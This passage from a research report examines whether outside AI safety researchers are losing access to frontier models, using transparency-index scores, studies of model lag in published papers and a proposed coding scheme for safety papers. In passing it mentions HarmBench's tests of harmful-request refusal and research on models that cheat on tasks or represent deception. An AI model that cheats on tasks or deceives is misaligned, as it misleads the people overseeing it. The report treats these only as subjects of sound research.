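A similar calculation shows which companies earned the point for intermediate tokens, one of the six public indicators mentioned above, in all but four cases. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, which means 32 points in total. Of these, 18 came from IBM's training code, three sets of open weights, seven change logs and seven sets of terms of use. The remaining 14 are possible only if all seven companies earned both of the other points, for intermediate tokens and for guidance on responsible use. Anthropic also earned the tokens point, because it scored 100% in the group that contains it, and Mistral did not, because it scored zero there.

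For safe harbor and responsible disclosure, the group percentages show only that IBM has both, Writer has at least one, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI have neither. Stanford CRFM also publishes a report on each company, such as the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, with a score for each indicator. Anyone who extends the subscore should replace the ranges below with those scores.

| Company | Points on the six settled items | Score out of 6 | Possible score out of 9 |
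|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | All six | 6 | 9 |
| Writer | Researcher credits, pre-deployment evaluation, versioning | 3 | 5–6 |
| AI21 Labs | Open weights, external evaluation, versioning | 3 | 4–6 |
| Anthropic | Researcher credits, external evaluation, versioning | 3 | 4–6 |
| Amazon | Specialized access, external evaluation | 2 | 3–5 |
| Google | Researcher credits, versioning | 2 | 3–5 |
| Meta | Researcher credits, open weights | 2 | 3–5 |
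| OpenAI | External evaluation, versioning | 2 | 3–5 |
| Alibaba | Open weights, versioning | 2 | 2–3 |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | 1 | 1–2 |
| Mistral | None | 0 | 0–2 |
| Midjourney | None | 0 | 0–1 |
| xAI | None | 0 | 0–1 |
| **Average** | | **2.0** | **2.8–4.3** |

The average company earned a third of the six settled points, compared with 41% of the points on the whole index. IBM's perfect score is of little use to people who study frontier models. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which puts the model in a different class from o3 or Claude 4.

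Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has the point for pre-deployment evaluation, although both work with outside evaluators before release and both earned the point for disclosing contractors. The short definition doesn't explain this, so either the full scoring notes must include a further requirement or the paper's counts contain an error. Either way, a zero here is poor evidence that nobody outside the company tested the model. Only IBM and Writer have this point, and only Amazon and IBM have the point for specialized access. All three companies wrote their own reports. A company that stopped writing reports could lose these points even if it treated evaluators as before.

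The subscore is also a bad guide to which company's model a researcher can do the most with. Anthropic scores 3 out of 6 and DeepSeek scores 1, but anyone with the hardware can download DeepSeek-R1, fine-tune it and record its activations, while Claude 4's weights aren't public. Open weights count for one point, the same as a page explaining when old versions will be retired. For a researcher who wants to study a model's internals, that single item is more useful than the total.

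### What can be compared across editions

Most of the nine items have no comparable scores from before 2025. The 2025 edition introduced the item on intermediate tokens and the whole group of questions that contains safe harbor and responsible disclosure. Earlier editions included questions about access to the model and outside risk evaluation, but worded them differently, so scores on the old questions cannot stand in for scores on the new ones. A nine-item subscore for 2023 or 2024 would therefore be invented data. Only open weights and versioning can be compared fairly directly across editions.

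The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Mistral for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 2024 and for Medium 3, a closed one, in 2025. Amazon's policy on new versions also changed. In 2024 it promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, though its cloud service still labels each model with a stage in its life cycle. Such policies matter to anyone who needs the same model to stay available until a study is finished.

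AI21 Labs and IBM instead moved from closed to open weights. AI21 went from the closed Jurassic-2 to the open Jamba 1.6. The IBM Granite model scored in 2024 was available only through IBM's watsonx platform, but IBM published the weights of its successor in the index, Granite 3.3. Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only Meta's flagship was open in 2023, while both Meta's and AI21's were open in 2025. Their average total score rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025. Transparency and the number of open flagships therefore increased from 2023 to 2025, although transparency fell after 2024. In the nine-company panel, one company closed its flagship between 2024 and 2025 and two opened theirs. The open-weights item therefore does not support the claim that access is narrowing, but three companies are too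 few to refute it.

If the next edition keeps the 2025 indicators, all nine access items can be properly compared for the first time. The total score may still mislead, this time by overstating access. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores. Their data indicators already follow the EU's template. The new summaries alone could therefore raise the total by several points, even if developers withdrew fine-tuning or gave evaluators less time that year.

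### Two other indices

According to Help Net Security, the AI Index found that an API was the most common form of release among the notable models it tracked in 2025, and that few developers published their training code. The article describes this as a shift towards restricted access but gives no figure for an earlier year. Even with one, a change in the share of API releases would be hard to interpret. The share rises when a developer offers a model through an API instead of publishing its weights, which narrows access, but also when a developer sells API access to a model it would otherwise have kept private, which widens access.

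The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give companies letter grades. The index's indicator on support for external safety research, the source of the comparison mentioned above, is much more directly about access than most FMTI items. But the experts grade broader areas that combine several indicators, so the index has no separate score for external research to compare between editions.

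The overall grades are too coarse to fill the gap. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+, in both the July and December 2025 editions. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company did better than a C+ in the July 2026 edition either. In that edition, the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. If a company can weaken its commitments without changing the top grade, a change in one indicator is unlikely to affect that grade. The criticism also concerns safety commitments in general, so it does not establish that these companies gave researchers less access.

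The indicator's written entries are more useful than the grades. To find a trend, one would copy each company's entry from every edition into a table that records the kind of access, the model, the number of people who had access and the dates. The table needs dates because an entry can remain after the access has ended, or disappear because an editor shortened the text. It needs the model because some entries, such as those for Google DeepMind's and xAI's open weights, concern models behind the frontier. Small counts can also exaggerate change. If a second outsider received the employee-level access that Anthropic gave to one researcher, the count would double, but the effect on the field would be negligible.

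## Which models published research evaluates, and how old they are

Unlike transparency indices, which record what companies disclose, published papers record which models outside researchers used. If researchers were losing access to the best models, their papers might fall further behind the frontier. Four studies from 2026 bear on this. Papers tend to test models well behind the best ones on sale, and the gap seems to be growing. But researchers use old models for many reasons, and these studies contain little evidence that lost access is the main one. Their samples come from medicine, education, coding and other applied work, and none reports separately on AI safety papers.

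### How far behind the typical paper is

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap in capability points. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched words such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and list the models each paper tested. This left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they subtracted the highest ECI score among the listed models from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

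The gap could be calculated for only 12,668 papers, mainly because many of the others used models with no ECI score. The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six had no gap because its authors had tested the best model on sale. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45).

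Despite this growth, the models in papers must have improved by roughly 8 points a year, since the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period.

The models were often quite old. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most common main model in every quarter from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. GPT-4o then replaced it and was still the most common in early 2026. The median gap differed a lot between fields. It was 3.09 points in papers on scientific reasoning and 12.63 points in papers on education.

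The paper's main chart shows a larger gap, which rises from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. The chart compares the average model in papers with the frontier in the month of publication, so the gap includes the time that papers spend in review. The claim that the gap has nearly tripled is based on these figures, which measure something different from the 10.45 figure.

Identifying a paper's main model was also harder than expected. Two people who did it independently for 177 papers agreed 72% of the time, below the preregistered standard. The researchers' plan required them to stop and revise the procedure, but they went ahead, and later applied a mechanical rule that always takes the highest-scoring model on the list. This rule favours the papers. Using the least favourable model on each list instead gives a median gap of 14.01.

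### What the assumed test dates do to the headline

Calculating the gap requires knowing when the researchers ran their test, but most papers don't include that date. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search for a date, only 877 (18.4%) gave one. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later. They chose 180 days because it is close to the typical time between submission and publication in these fields.

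A paper published in mid-January 2026 therefore gets a test date in mid-July 2025. If the test took place in January 2025, the rule would compare the paper's model with an extra half-year of models released after the test. At the frontier's average pace, that adds about 6 points to the gap.

A large part of the headline figure depends on the assumed delay. The median gap was 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 points with a delay of 365 days. This 11-point difference is close to what the frontier gains in a year.

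The 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with an ECI score required no guess about when the tests were run. Their median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure and very close to the result for a one-year delay. One explanation is that researchers usually run their tests about a year before they publish, so the 180-day rule makes their choice of models look more out of date than it was.

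But the dated papers also differ from the rest. Dates appeared in 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers. The papers with available full text came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller. Papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had three to five times the odds of giving a date, compared with papers on models from lesser-known developers, whose models probably trail the frontier by more. The dated papers might therefore have had a small gap under any rule. Applying the 180-day rule to these same 746 papers would test this directly. If their median jumped from 3.5 to about 10, the rule would explain the difference, but if it barely moved, the dated papers would be more current than the others.

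Some evidence suggests that 180 days is too short for journals. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model named in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which are posted without waiting for peer review. If both groups chose their models in the same way, journal publication would add about 11 months. However, Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide variety of tasks, so the medians describe only these 40 studies. Iacono also selected and coded them alone, using an AI system to help find candidates and check dates, and finished the project in two days.

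Vague model names also make the gap harder to measure. Gringras and Salahshoor treat a bare mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in a paper from 2026, when the product ran on much newer models. Among papers from 2025 and 2026, 995 have GPT-3.5 or something older as their main model, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. This group has a median gap of 29.35 points and makes up nearly half of the tenth of all papers that are furthest behind. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the model behind "ChatGPT" from the date, the overall median fell only to 9.01. The effect on the trend could be larger, because the rule penalises a recent paper for every model released since 2023. Better reporting would solve this, but only 7 of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit identified the exact version tested.

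The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The median gap stayed above zero under every assumed delay, and also when either of two other capability scales replaced the ECI. The gap grew by at least 1.83 points a year under every delay tested. But all these checks assume a constant delay between 2023 and 2026. If the delay instead lengthened from six months to twelve as researchers moved from quick tests of a new product to longer projects, the 180-day rule would overstate the gap by about 6 points by the end of the period. That is around 2 points a year, or half of the reported growth.

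### When a faster frontier widens the gap

Even with perfect dates, some of the growth could occur because, as noted earlier, a constant lag in months becomes a wider gap in points when the frontier speeds up. Suppose every research team tests the best model on sale and publishes exactly seven months later. If the frontier gains 8 ECI points a year, the model in a new paper is 8 × 7/12, or about 5 points, behind when the paper appears. If the frontier gains 15 points a year, the same lag produces a gap of 15 × 7/12, or about 9 points. The gap nearly doubles, although the teams take no longer to publish and developers withhold nothing.

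The gap in points can grow when the frontier speeds up, even if papers stay equally far behind in time. At the average pace of 12.5 points a year, a gap of 10.45 points corresponds to being ten months behind. If papers had always been ten months behind, and the frontier had sped up from 8 points a year to 15 over the three years, the gap would have grown from 6.7 points to 12.5. That is just under 2 points a year, or a little less than half of the reported 4.07. The 8 and the 15 are illustrative assumptions, so this shows only that the effect could be large. Measuring it would require converting each paper's gap into months and checking whether the gap in months also grows.

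### Lag measured in time

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag between model releases and the medical papers that name those models. They collected 11,628 records for January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and searched each title and abstract for the names of model families, such as GPT-4 or Gemini. About half of the records (5,775) named a family with a known release date. For each of these, they counted the quarters from the latest release of the newest family named to the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in mid-2026.

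Faster frontier progress cannot produce this result by itself, because a constant delay of seven months is still seven months at any pace. But the authors argue that the rise shouldn't be compared with zero either. Suppose half of a field's papers use a model family that gets no more updates, and the other half use families with a new release every quarter. If nobody switches families, the first half's models get one quarter older every quarter, and the mean lag rises by half a quarter every quarter. Because the lag should rise even if researchers change nothing, a rise above zero is little evidence of how they behave.

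Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore built a different benchmark, which keeps each model family's share of the papers at its 2023 level and lets only the age of each family change as it actually did. In this counterfactual, the mean lag would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The observed lag rose by 0.329 quarters per quarter, or 0.44 times as fast. By moving to newer families, researchers avoided about 56% of the increase in lag that would otherwise have occurred (95% interval 50% to 65%).

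Comparing with zero shows whether medical evidence is getting older, and by this measure it is. Comparing with the counterfactual better shows whether researchers are updating their choice of models, which they clearly are. But the counterfactual is an easy benchmark to beat, since it assumes that a field would keep using its 2023 mix of models for three and a half years. It also doesn't show how quickly researchers could have switched, or what stopped them.

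Two features of the data exaggerate the rise. The series starts when ChatGPT was only a few months old, so the first papers about it could not have had a long lag and some increase was inevitable. The analysis also counts "ChatGPT" as part of the GPT-3.5 family, which it classes as discontinued. A 2026 paper whose abstract mentions only ChatGPT therefore gets a lag of at least two years, whichever version the researchers used. This group is large, with 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT and a median lag of eight quarters.

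The study's separate check on model families still under development avoids most of the second problem. Among the 3,468 records naming such a family, the lag rose by 0.237 quarters per quarter, or about nine months over the whole period. I think this is the most credible figure in the study, though it may still be too high. A family counts as under development if its developer released any version after the start of 2024, so a family whose last version came out in mid-2024 would be included even though it aged by a full quarter every quarter in 2026.

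### Whether researchers keep downloadable models for longer

Researchers can keep using an open-weight model for as long as they like, but they lose access to an API-only model when its developer retires it. If researchers stopped using API-only models sooner than open-weight models of the same age, this would suggest that developers' decisions were cutting research short.

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, has the most relevant data. The study covers 62 language models and 108,514 papers that cite them, from 2019 to 2025. Trišović used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, as either use of the cited model in the research or only a mention. About 22,500 papers had used at least one of the 62 models. For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the number of papers using it per year, then calculated how long it took to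 reach peak use and how long its use stayed above half of that peak, which the study calls its lifespan.

Use typically rose, peaked and then declined, and this happened faster for newer models. Among the 57 models with a clear peak, each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. The 2023 models had only three years of data, so each model's curve is based on very few points. When the analysis includes only models observed for at least four years, the yearly reduction in time to peak falls from 27% to 18%, so the trend is probably real but its rate is less certain.

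The study can't show whether API-only models fare differently. Of the 55 models in its subgroup comparison of time to peak, 53 have open weights and 52 have no API. It reports no separate result for closed models, and two would be too few to provide one. Trišović writes that a model's release year predicts its lifespan better than its openness does, but with so few closed models, the data could hardly have shown anything else.

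The figures for API access are only slightly more informative. After adjusting for release year, size and other characteristics, models with an API had been used in about five times as many papers as models without one. But so few models had an API that the true factor could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 20. A larger factor would also be hard to interpret, because the API models in the sample include GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were popular for many other reasons.

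However, the result for open models alone is useful, because their time to peak and their lifespan shrank by the same 27% and 23% a year. Nobody can withdraw a model that researchers have already downloaded, so lost access does not explain the decline. Researchers presumably moved to newer models they preferred. A shorter life in the literature is therefore weak evidence of lost access even for closed models, unless someone can show that use fell when the developer retired the model. A study of retired models in biomedical papers provides more direct evidence on this.

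### Lost access and the other explanations

Gringras and Salahshoor list publication delay and the cost of API access among the possible reasons for the growing gap, but they do not estimate how much each contributes. Together, the four studies show a little more, mostly about which explanations have some support.

Publication delay almost certainly affects how old the evaluated models are. It would explain why the journal articles in Iacono's audit used much older models than the preprints did. The medical data show a similar pattern. The median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, while the median preprint tested one released one quarter before.

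Bin Tareaf and colleagues nevertheless argue that trials lag mainly because the researchers running them chose discontinued models, not because research is slow. Discontinued models appeared in 62% of trials, compared with 16% of preprints. When they looked only at model families still under development, the difference in lag between trials and other studies disappeared.

This argument doesn't work because of how the lag is defined. A paper that names GPT-4 is assigned the date of the latest GPT-4 release at publication, whichever version it tested. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in 2025 therefore has the same lag as a preprint that appeared on the same day and tested GPT-4 a week earlier. The measure cannot detect slow research within a model family, so the difference had to be small. A slow trial is also more likely to have started when GPT-3.5 was the obvious model to use,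 so its use of a discontinued model may itself be a result of the delay.

**Choice of a cheaper tier** is the explanation with the clearest numbers. Developers often sell a large model alongside a smaller, cheaper one, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers, about a third of those they could score, whose main model was weaker than another from the same family that was already on sale. They counted only stronger models released within 90 days of the tested one.

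The median difference between the siblings was 12.63 points, but this depends heavily on one pair. In 2,588 of the papers, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates are 90 days apart in the data. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which puts the pair over the 90-day limit and lowers the median difference to 8.54. Many of these papers may also have identified their model only as "ChatGPT". Still, in a substantial share of cases, the developer was selling a better model that the researchers did not use.

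**Price** may explain why published research evaluates older models. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that academics whose grants don't cover API costs end up testing older models on free plans. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it in these samples. Unlike publication delay, price can limit access, because a researcher who can't afford a model lacks access to it. But an old model in a paper shows at most that cost was an obstacle at the time. Showing that access is narrowing would require evidence that the best models have become less affordable for researchers.

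**Habit** would look much the same in the data. Three of the preprints in Iacono's audit appeared on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model tested in each was between 455 and 722 days old. Peer review can't have delayed a preprint, so the researchers either worked slowly or chose models that were already old. Some may have had good reasons, such as comparing their results with earlier work on the same model, while others may have reused code written for it. Price can't have been the obstacle where the newer model was cheaper, and a dated price list would show how often it was.

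**Lost access** is the hardest explanation to test with these studies. Gringras and Salahshoor's frontier includes only publicly available models, so models that developers withhold can't contribute to the median gap of 10.45 points. The gap can reflect some access restrictions, such as a model being unavailable in a researcher's country or refusing her prompts, but the study has no data on how common these are.

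The gap can shrink even when access gets worse. If developers stopped selling their best models, the public frontier would stop advancing while researchers caught up, and papers would appear more current each year. Retiring old models has a similar effect. If a researcher loses access to GPT-4 partway through a project and has to start again with a newer model, her paper will have a smaller gap.

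The medical data show that researchers were able to use a growing variety of models, which is one sign against a general loss of access. The number of model families named in a quarter's papers rose from 5 in early 2023 to 37 in mid-2026, and the most popular family's share of mentions fell from 72% to 25%. Some of this change was bound to happen, because many more families existed by mid-2026 and the number of papers per quarter had grown 45-fold.

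Separating these explanations would require asking researchers directly. A short survey of researchers with recent papers could cover which model they would have liked to test, when they chose the one they used, and whether the obstacle was price, refusals, availability or time. Their answers could then be checked against a dated list of the models on sale.

The gap in safety research might be quite different from the gap in medicine or education. Someone who studies how a model represents deception internally may deliberately choose a small open-weight model, which would produce a large gap. The gap would be almost zero for researchers testing whether the newest models cheat on tasks, because they need those models as soon as they come out. Even among the applied fields, the median gap in education was four times that in scientific reasoning, so a figure for AI safety has to come from a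 separate count of safety papers.

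## How to count the models that AI safety papers study

The best precedent for a separate count of safety papers is Bucknall and Trager's, from April 2023. They collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, then added papers that cited them. They excluded surveys, opinion pieces, philosophical work and papers mainly about reinforcement learning, which left 66 papers. For each paper, they recorded the research area, the models studied, how its authors got access to those models, and which of 19 forms of access they used, from basic sampling to editing a model's activations.

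| Authors | Own or employer's model | API | Open-source model | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Firms and universities together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

University researchers mostly used models they could download, and researchers at firms mostly used their firms' own models. The choice also depended on the kind of research. Five of the six papers that relied only on an API were evaluations. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied only on an API, probably because their methods needed more access than an API offered. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, and interpretability papers were the most likely to inspect or change a model's internals.

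These figures make a weak baseline for a trend. Only 18 papers came from universities, and at most seven of those used an API. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share of university papers using an API could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The sample wasn't random, because the search began with the five organisations' publications and found other groups' papers through citations. The "firms" category also includes Redwood Research, whose staff are outsiders to OpenAI or Anthropic. The column for authors' own models combines companies' flagship models with the tiny transformers that interpretability researchers train for experiments, which a university could train too.

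Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, most for about half an hour. Seven, all of whom worked mainly in academia, said that access significantly influenced which projects they pursued. They wanted to fine-tune strong models, including with reinforcement learning, and to study abilities that appeared only in the largest ones. Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the available models. One said that OpenAI replaced a model in its API when they were halfway through analysing it. Researchers who built evaluations were more content because they could still do a lot by sampling, although a PhD student found it expensive to collect enough samples for statistically significant results.

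### What exists since 2023

No later count limited to safety papers has been found, so there is no trend to report. The closest count covers papers on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reliance on proprietary APIs in that literature fell from 32.2% in 2023 to 19.9% in 2024 and 11.1% in 2025, while open-weight use rose from 12.2% to 25.0% over the same years. It attributes the shift to a growing preference for reproducible work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Meta's open-weight LLaMA models were the most used in research on foundation models. Neither result can substitute for a count of safety papers, many of which evaluate closed products.

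The closest thing to a ready-made list of safety papers is the dataset that Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) built for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author at one of five companies or six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate. They classified the papers using only titles and abstracts, so the dataset doesn't record which models the papers studied, and someone would have to get the full texts to find out.

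The list also leaves out most of the outside researchers this count is meant to cover. It includes a paper by METR or Apollo Research only if a co-author worked at one of the 11 institutions. Its definition of safety includes bias and privacy, but a user could filter the eight categories to keep only alignment, interpretability and evaluation. For company papers, Strauss and colleagues drew partly on a public list by Delaney, Guest and Williams, which is restricted to technical safety research before deployment. Using both lists could save weeks of searching, but a count of outside researchers needs a broader search.

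### Choosing the papers

The first step is to write a rule for what counts as a safety paper. A workable rule would include any paper that reports an experiment on a language model and whose main aim is to measure or reduce harm from AI systems. The search has to cover preprints, conference proceedings, company websites and research forums, because much independent safety work never reaches a journal and the OpenAlex catalogue contained no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues used it.

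Bucknall and Trager excluded papers that gave too little information about the models they used. That suited their purpose, but a count that tracks change over time should keep such papers and mark the model as unknown. Otherwise, a change in how carefully researchers report their methods could look like a change in which models they study.

The researcher then draws a random sample of, say, 50 papers by outside authors from each quarter, dating each paper by its first public version. This avoids most of the publication delay that complicates the results from medicine. Sampling by quarter spreads the papers over the year, but conference deadlines make some quarters unusual, so comparisons should be between whole years or the same quarter of different years.

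### Recording the models

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, has published code that automates much of the reading. It searches the full text of papers for names on a list of models, then uses trained classifiers to discard false matches, since "Solar" usually means the sun and "Gemini", "Falcon" and "Llama" also have other meanings. Another classifier identifies whether the authors used the model or only mentioned it. Dunivin ran the code on 21 million articles from all of science and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026.

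Counting the models that papers mention can give different results from counting the models they use. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, counted mentions in preprints and found closed models ahead of open ones by 2024. But an author who fine-tunes Llama will often mention GPT-4 in the introduction, so a count of mentions overstates how many people work with the famous closed models.

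Automatic classifiers can also mistake mentions of a model for use. Trišović's classifier, which makes the same distinction for citations, wrongly labelled 6% of background sentences as use. The error rate is higher for whole papers, because a paper counts as using the model if even one sentence is labelled as use. If errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences about GPT-4 has a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of a false positive. Trišović corrects for this statistically. A count of safety papers needs the same correction or a person to check each positive result, particularly as long sections on related work are common.

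Dunivin's results are also for model families, which are too coarse a unit for this count. Alibaba's Qwen family is mostly open-weight, so coding the whole family that way would misclassify its closed models. Coders should copy each model's exact name and snapshot. *HarmBench* (2024), a test of how well models refuse harmful requests, gives this detail, listing GPT-4 0613 and GPT-4 Turbo 1106 as separate models.

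For every model, the coder also records whether it was studied or used as a tool. Safety researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes several studies that use GPT-4 this way. A paper that tests only Llama but uses GPT-4 as the grader needs much less from OpenAI than a paper that studies GPT-4. Some models have both roles. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the same dated version of GPT-4o is both one of 22 models tested and the main judge of the answers.

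Dunivin discards authors' disclosures that they used AI to write or to search the literature, which makes sense when counting the models that papers study. Anyone studying Nardo's worry that outsiders will have weaker AI assistants than insiders would want to keep those disclosures, although few of them will name an exact model.

### Recording the access and the authors

A paper shows the access its authors used, which may be less than they had. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and only asks it questions has full access to the weights but does black-box research. The coding sheet therefore needs one column for how the authors got access to the model and another for what they did with it.

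| Column | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and snapshot, or "unknown" |
| Role | Object of study, tool or both |
| Route | Public API, special arrangement, downloaded weights, employer's model, or a model the authors trained |
| Access used | Each of the seven kinds of access, yes or no |
| Authors | Laboratory, laboratory-partnered or outside |
| Stated limits | Anything the authors say they could not test, and why |

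The last column may be the most direct evidence of access in a published paper. *HarmBench* leaves out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models because the company had not guaranteed to keep them available past June 2024. It also explains that the APIs for Claude and Gemini had filters the researchers could not remove, so they could not directly measure how robust the models themselves were. A count of such remarks would be incomplete because researchers don't have to make them, but each one identifies a specific obstacle and its date.

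Author categories should depend on who made the model. An OpenAI employee who tests Claude through the public API is an outsider to Anthropic. "Laboratory" means all the authors work for the developer of a closed model in the study. "Laboratory-partnered" means some of them do, or the paper discloses special access, such as to a pre-release version. All other papers are "outside". If a paper covers several developers' models, the coder classifies it separately for each developer.

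Strauss and colleagues instead divide each paper among institutions by the share of its authors who work at each, so a paper with two OpenAI employees among four authors counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This works for measuring research output but would be misleading for access, because one employee among ten authors may be able to run every experiment on an unreleased model.

The main result is then:

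closed share = outside papers that study at least one closed model ÷ outside papers that study any language model

Papers with unknown models turn this into a range, as missing data did for breadth.

### Checking the coders

Two people should independently code the same 100 or so papers, drawn from all years. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two coders who guessed would still agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

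κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each coder calls 35% of papers closed, and the two agree on 90% of all papers. By chance they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.545) ÷ 0.455, or 0.78. Each column needs its own kappa, because coders will probably agree more on a model's name than on whether the authors had a special arrangement. If coders list every model, they don't have to choose a main one, which the coders in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit often disagreed about.

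Both people should code the papers in random order instead of year by year. Coders change their habits as they go, and with papers in date order that drift would look like a trend.

Language models can do a first pass through the papers cheaply. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimated the cost of feeding 56,800 conference papers to GPT-4.1 at $1,476.80, which is under three cents a paper. At that price, the time people need to check the results limits the sample size.

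### How many papers a trend needs

In an invented example, a researcher codes 200 outside papers a year, and the closed share falls from 40% to 30%. The 95% interval for the fall is

10 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) × 100 = 10 ± 9.3 points,

or roughly 1 to 19 points. The share probably fell, but the data can't distinguish a trivial fall from a collapse. Comparing two quarters of 50 papers each would give an interval from a rise of 9 points to a fall of 29, which is no use at all. To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the researcher would need about 690 papers a year, and the field may not produce that many papers by outsiders.

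Coding errors make this worse. If coders misclassify 10% of open papers as closed and 10% of closed papers as open, true shares of 40% and 30% appear as 42% and 34%. The apparent fall shrinks from 10 points to 8, with an interval from −1 to 17, so the researcher can no longer rule out that nothing changed. In general, an error rate of e in both directions multiplies any real change by 1 − 2e.

### When the field changes and access doesn't

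A second invented example has no sampling error. Suppose 60% of behavioural papers, which study what models do, use closed models, and no interpretability papers do, because they need a model's internals. If interpretability grows from 20% to 40% of the field, the closed share falls from 48% (0.80 × 60%) to 36% (0.60 × 60%). That 12-point fall is bigger than the one in the first example, even though no researcher's access has changed.

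The usual remedy is to report each research area separately and to calculate the overall share using the first year's mix of areas. In this example, the adjusted share stays at 48%. The adjustment can also show a fall that doesn't appear in the raw share. If the closed share of behavioural papers dropped from 60% to 48% while interpretability papers disappeared, the raw share would be 48% in both years, but the adjusted share would fall to 38%.

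Comparisons over time should hold constant the country where researchers work, as well as their research area. Dunivin estimates that, after controlling for date and field, the odds of choosing an open-weight model are 2.23 times as high at Chinese institutions as at others. Researchers in China wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers that used a single model family but account for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. More safety papers from China would therefore lower the share that use closed models, even if researchers in other countries changed nothing.

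In Dunivin's data, the share of papers that used more than one model family rose from 45% in 2023 to 64% in 2026. A paper that tests ten models is likely to include at least one closed model, so this trend raises the share of papers that use a closed model. Reporting single-model papers separately would be sensible.

However, an adjusted figure may leave out part of what the count is meant to measure. If outsiders take up interpretability because they can't do the behavioural work they wanted to do on closed models, the change in the field's mix is itself a result of lost access. Anyone publishing the count should include both the raw and adjusted shares, though only the researchers can say why they switched to interpretability.

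The closed share measures which models researchers chose, and they may have good reasons to choose open ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) tells researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible and reviewers to demand a justification for any inference from a closed one. If the field follows that advice, the closed share will fall no matter how much access developers give. Better open models would have the same effect. Dunivin attributes the recent growth in open-weight use across science to strong Chinese models, and use of Llama and Mistral fell from 2025 to 2026.

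Counting only papers in which outside researchers fine-tune a closed model or read its log probabilities would reveal more about access than a broader count. One could compare the quarterly counts with the dates when developers added or withdrew those features. If the count for one developer's models fell sharply just after it withdrew a feature, and counts for other developers' models did not, the drop would be hard to explain by changes in research fashion.

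### The studies nobody published

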